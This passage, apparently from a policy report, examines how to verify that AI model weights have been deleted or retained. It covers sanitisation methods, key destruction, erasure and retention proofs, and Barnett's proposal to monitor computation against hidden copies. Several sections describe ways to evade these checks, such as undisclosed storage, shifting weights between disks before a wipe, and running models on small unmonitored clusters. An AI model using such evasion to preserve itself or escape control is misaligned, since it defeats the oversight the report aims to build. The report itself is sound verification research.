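| Clear | Overwrite all the storage that a user can reach | Stops simple recovery with ordinary tools |
| Purge | Use the device's built-in erase commands, or destroy an encryption key | Stops laboratory recovery, and the device may still be usable |
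| Destroy | Melt, burn or break down the device | Stops laboratory recovery, and nobody can use the device again |

Overwriting can miss data on modern drives, which often have more storage than the user can reach. The draft describes a 1,024 GB drive on which the user can reach only 900 GB. Overwriting those 900 GB could leave up to 124 GB of old data behind, enough for a complete small model. Purge commands are better at reaching the hidden areas, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly.

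Physical destruction can also fail. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory. Because drives now store data so densely, the draft advises against shredding or pulverising them unless the data is of the lowest sensitivity.

### Destroying the encryption key

If a developer encrypts its weights before storing them, it can make the stored file unreadable by destroying the key. A common type of key is 256 bits long, so erasing 32 bytes can be enough for an 810 GB file, and this typically takes a fraction of a second. Destroying the key may also be the only way to purge cloud storage, because customers usually can't access the physical drives.

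The method fails if anyone still has another key or an unencrypted copy. Suppose Alder Labs, the invented company from the sample register, encrypts the weights of Alder 5 and stores them at two sites. An inspector watches staff destroy the key. The model still survives if any of these exists:

- An unencrypted copy, such as one that a research team saved before Alder turned on encryption.
- A second copy of the key, in a backup or with an escrow agent.
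- An encrypted copy of the key, along with the "wrapping" key that unlocks it.
- A copy of the weights that a partner encrypted with its own key.

The draft tells organisations not to rely on key destruction if they stored sensitive data on a device before encrypting it, or don't know whether they did. They also need to destroy every copy of the key. BitRaser's *nist 800 88 r2 media sanitization guidelines*, a summary by a company that sells erasure software, reports that the final edition has similar warnings.

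Deletion is harder for a company that has divided its key among several organisations as a precaution against bankruptcy. It has to persuade enough of them to destroy their parts, and it can't easily check that they have.

### Three claims about deletion

When a company announces that it has deleted a model, it could mean any of three things:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
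|---|---|---|
| We erased this device | Serial number, erasure log, a witness, or the remains of the device | The erase command may have missed some storage |
| We erased every copy in our records | A certificate for each device, matched to a register that the company has recently reconciled, plus proof that it destroyed all the keys | The register may be incomplete |
| No copy exists | No complete proof; transfer logs, searches and interviews can make it more likely | Someone may have made a copy that left no trace |

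Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft recommends a certificate for each erased device, recording details such as its serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result. It also notes that if an organisation hasn't tracked its devices throughout their lives, the certificates show that it erased the devices they cover, but not whether it erased all its devices.

Even perfect certificates do almost nothing to support the third claim, because a company with a hidden copy could produce exactly the same ones. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has a hidden copy. Certificates for the known copies shouldn't change that estimate, but access logs might. If the logs would reveal secret copying 80 per cent of the time, and an honest company's logs are always clean, then clean logs reduce the chance to:

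(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2 per cent

Further evidence can reduce it again, but not to zero. The figures are illustrative, and an inspector would have trouble estimating the real ones, especially the share of secret copying that the logs would reveal.

An inspector can come much closer to proving what happened to a radioactive source. A hospital's caesium-137 source with an original activity of 50.9 TBq should have about 40 TBq left after ten years. The inspector can check its serial number, measure its radiation and watch workers put it into a container at a disposal site. If everything matches, the hospital no longer has that source. It might have another that it never declared, but no one can have copied the one in the container.

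### Monitoring computation as a backstop

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses models so dangerous that governments would want nobody to run them. He concludes that deleting such a model wouldn't be enough, because verifiable deletion is still an unsolved problem. Tamper-proof logs of the training would help, but someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, for example by measuring a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer, which has the chips in its own building, than for an outside thief.

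Barnett therefore proposes that governments monitor computation as well, since a hidden copy has no effect until someone runs it. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. They would also watch for weights leaving the developer. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could have the chips switched off and let rival states' inspectors confirm they were off. This would show that those chips weren't running the model, but the weights could still exist.

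*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to watch for weights leaving a data centre. Devices on every data cable into or out of the centre would hash everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand the data behind a hash and have a secure facility check it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network monitoring, and would check random samples of the records to keep costs down. A network tap wouldn't detect a drive carried out of the building, or data sent before the tap was installed.

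Barnett acknowledges that monitoring may come too late, because the weights may already have escaped. It would also have to cover small clusters, since running a model takes only a few GPUs. He thinks this might be prohibitively difficult, and that it would cost far less never to train such a model. For most retired models, monitoring on this scale would be out of proportion to the danger. It makes more sense for the few whose escape could be catastrophic, but missing even one small cluster would also matter most for those models.

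### Proof of erasure

Researchers have developed protocols for proving that a device has erased its memory, even if the checker doesn't trust the device. The basic version has three steps:

1. The checker sends random data that is as large as the device's entire writable memory.
2. The device stores the data, which leaves no room for what was there before.
3. The checker asks for the data back and compares it with the original.

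The device can't save space by compressing the data, because random data doesn't compress. But the checker has to know how much memory there is. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires, in its definition of secure erasure, that the checker's data be the same size as the device's writable memory. If an inspector believes a server has 15 TB of storage when it has 16 TB, the server can store all the random data and still keep an 810 GB model.

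The device must also be unable to get help from another machine, or it could send the random data there and fetch the answers when asked. Earlier protocols mostly assumed that the device was isolated, which might require jamming its signals or putting it in a shielded enclosure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses timing instead. The checker asks for randomly chosen blocks and rejects slow replies, so a machine farther away than the device can't supply them in time.

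Sending terabytes of random data is slow, so in some versions the checker sends a short starting value and the device computes the data from it. A cheating device could then delete some of the data and recompute it when asked. To prevent this, the designers make each piece take longer to recompute than the time allowed for an answer.

These protocols come from work on small, cheap devices. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven of them on three microcontrollers. The protocols worked, although they could take several seconds on slow devices. The largest microcontroller had 440 KB of memory, and an 810 GB model is nearly two million times that size.

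Many protocols don't prove that all the memory has been erased. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that one older design can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of it. For a newer protocol, they give an example that guarantees the erasure of 90 per cent of an 8 KB memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. That may be enough to remove a virus from a sensor, but the same percentage of a server's 15 TB would leave 1.5 TB unaccounted for, which could hold a large model.

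Engineers have begun to try the idea on AI hardware. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports experiments on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The design requires a reply within one millisecond, in which time the server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. Recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes, so a server that had not stored the value would miss the deadline.

From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping 15 TB of disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to an average of 160 MiB per second. Everything has to be wiped at the same time, or the operator can move the weights from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. In a data centre, that could mean stopping every connected machine for a day.

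Some memory has to hold the software that does the wiping. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB per system. That is far too small for a large model, but an 810 GB model could be split across about 755 systems with a full GiB each. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

The same method could show that a chip has stayed idle. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes filling 99 per cent of a chip's memory with random data and asking for it back at the end of a period. With so little free memory, the chip couldn't have done much else. However, the operator could move the random data to a disk and bring it back later. The author also warns that the note probably contains major errors.

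A proof of erasure is therefore good evidence that a device was erased, if the inspector knows how much memory the device has. It doesn't replace purging or destroying a drive, because Bursuc and colleagues' protocols aren't designed to stop forensic laboratories from recovering erased data. It also can't reveal a copy on another drive.

### Proof of retention

To check that a company still has a model, an auditor needs to ask questions that the company can't predict and can answer only by using the file. The file's hash isn't enough, because the company could have computed it years ago, saved it and deleted the file.

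*A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) describes the basic method. The auditor prepares a list of questions and answers while it still has access to the file, and can then delete its copy. From time to time it picks a question at random, and the company computes the answer from one or more blocks of the stored file.

An auditor using this method can't safely reuse a question, so it needs a long enough list of them. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes an alternative in which the owner attaches a mathematical tag to each block before storage. The holder can then answer a question about many blocks with one short value, without sending the blocks. Retention proofs have an advantage over escrow because the auditor doesn't need to keep a copy that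 somebody could steal.

The auditor also doesn't have to check the whole file. Suppose that 1 per cent of the blocks are missing. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a block that is still there, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the loss is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent

If 1 per cent of a file is missing, 459 random checks reduce the chance of failing to detect the loss to below 1 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of the file that is missing and hardly at all on the file's size, so auditing a huge model takes little more work than auditing a small one.

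Alder 5 has 810 GB of weights in 27 files. If the auditor divides them into 810,000 blocks of 1 MB, 300 checks give these results:

| What is missing | Share of the model | Chance that 300 checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One block | About 0.0001% | 99.96% |
| 810 blocks | 0.1% | 74% |
| 8,100 blocks | 1% | 5% |
| One of the 27 files | 3.7% | About 1 in 80,000 |

Random checks are therefore very likely to catch a company that has deleted a model, or even one file of it, but likely to miss slight damage. The company can guard against slight damage by adding redundant blocks before storage, which let it rebuild the file if a few blocks are lost. With enough redundancy to repair a 1 per cent loss, it can repair most of the losses that the auditor is likely to miss.

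A proof of possession shows that the holder probably has most of a file's blocks. A proof of retrievability, an idea that *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (2016) credits to Juels and Kaliski, shows that someone could recover the whole file. *Audita* (2019) notes that redundant blocks can turn a proof of possession into a proof of retrievability. An archive needs proof of retrievability because a model with missing weights may not work properly.

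Anthropic could use such a proof to back up its promise to preserve old models. The proof would show that the company could still retrieve the file, but not how many copies it had or where they were. If the file was encrypted, the company could pass every check even after losing the key, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model is usable would need to see it run.

### Checking that the file is the real model

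A company could register a file of random numbers, keep it for thirty years and correctly answer every question about it. It could also delete a worthless file in front of an inspector and keep the real weights. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the file contains the model's weights before a proof of retention or destruction means anything.

It is easiest to check that an archived file contains the deployed model while the model is still in service. The auditor can load the file on a separate machine, send the same prompts to it and to the public service, and compare the answers. The same model can give slightly different answers, so the auditor needs enough prompts to distinguish this variation from the differences between two models. If the answers match closely, the auditor records the file's hash and prepares the retention questions from that file.

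This doesn't work for a shelved model, which has no public service to compare with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using evidence from training instead. Chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the saved hashes. The paper estimates that hashing on the chips is one to five years away. It would have to be in place before training began, so it can't help identify models that are already in storage.
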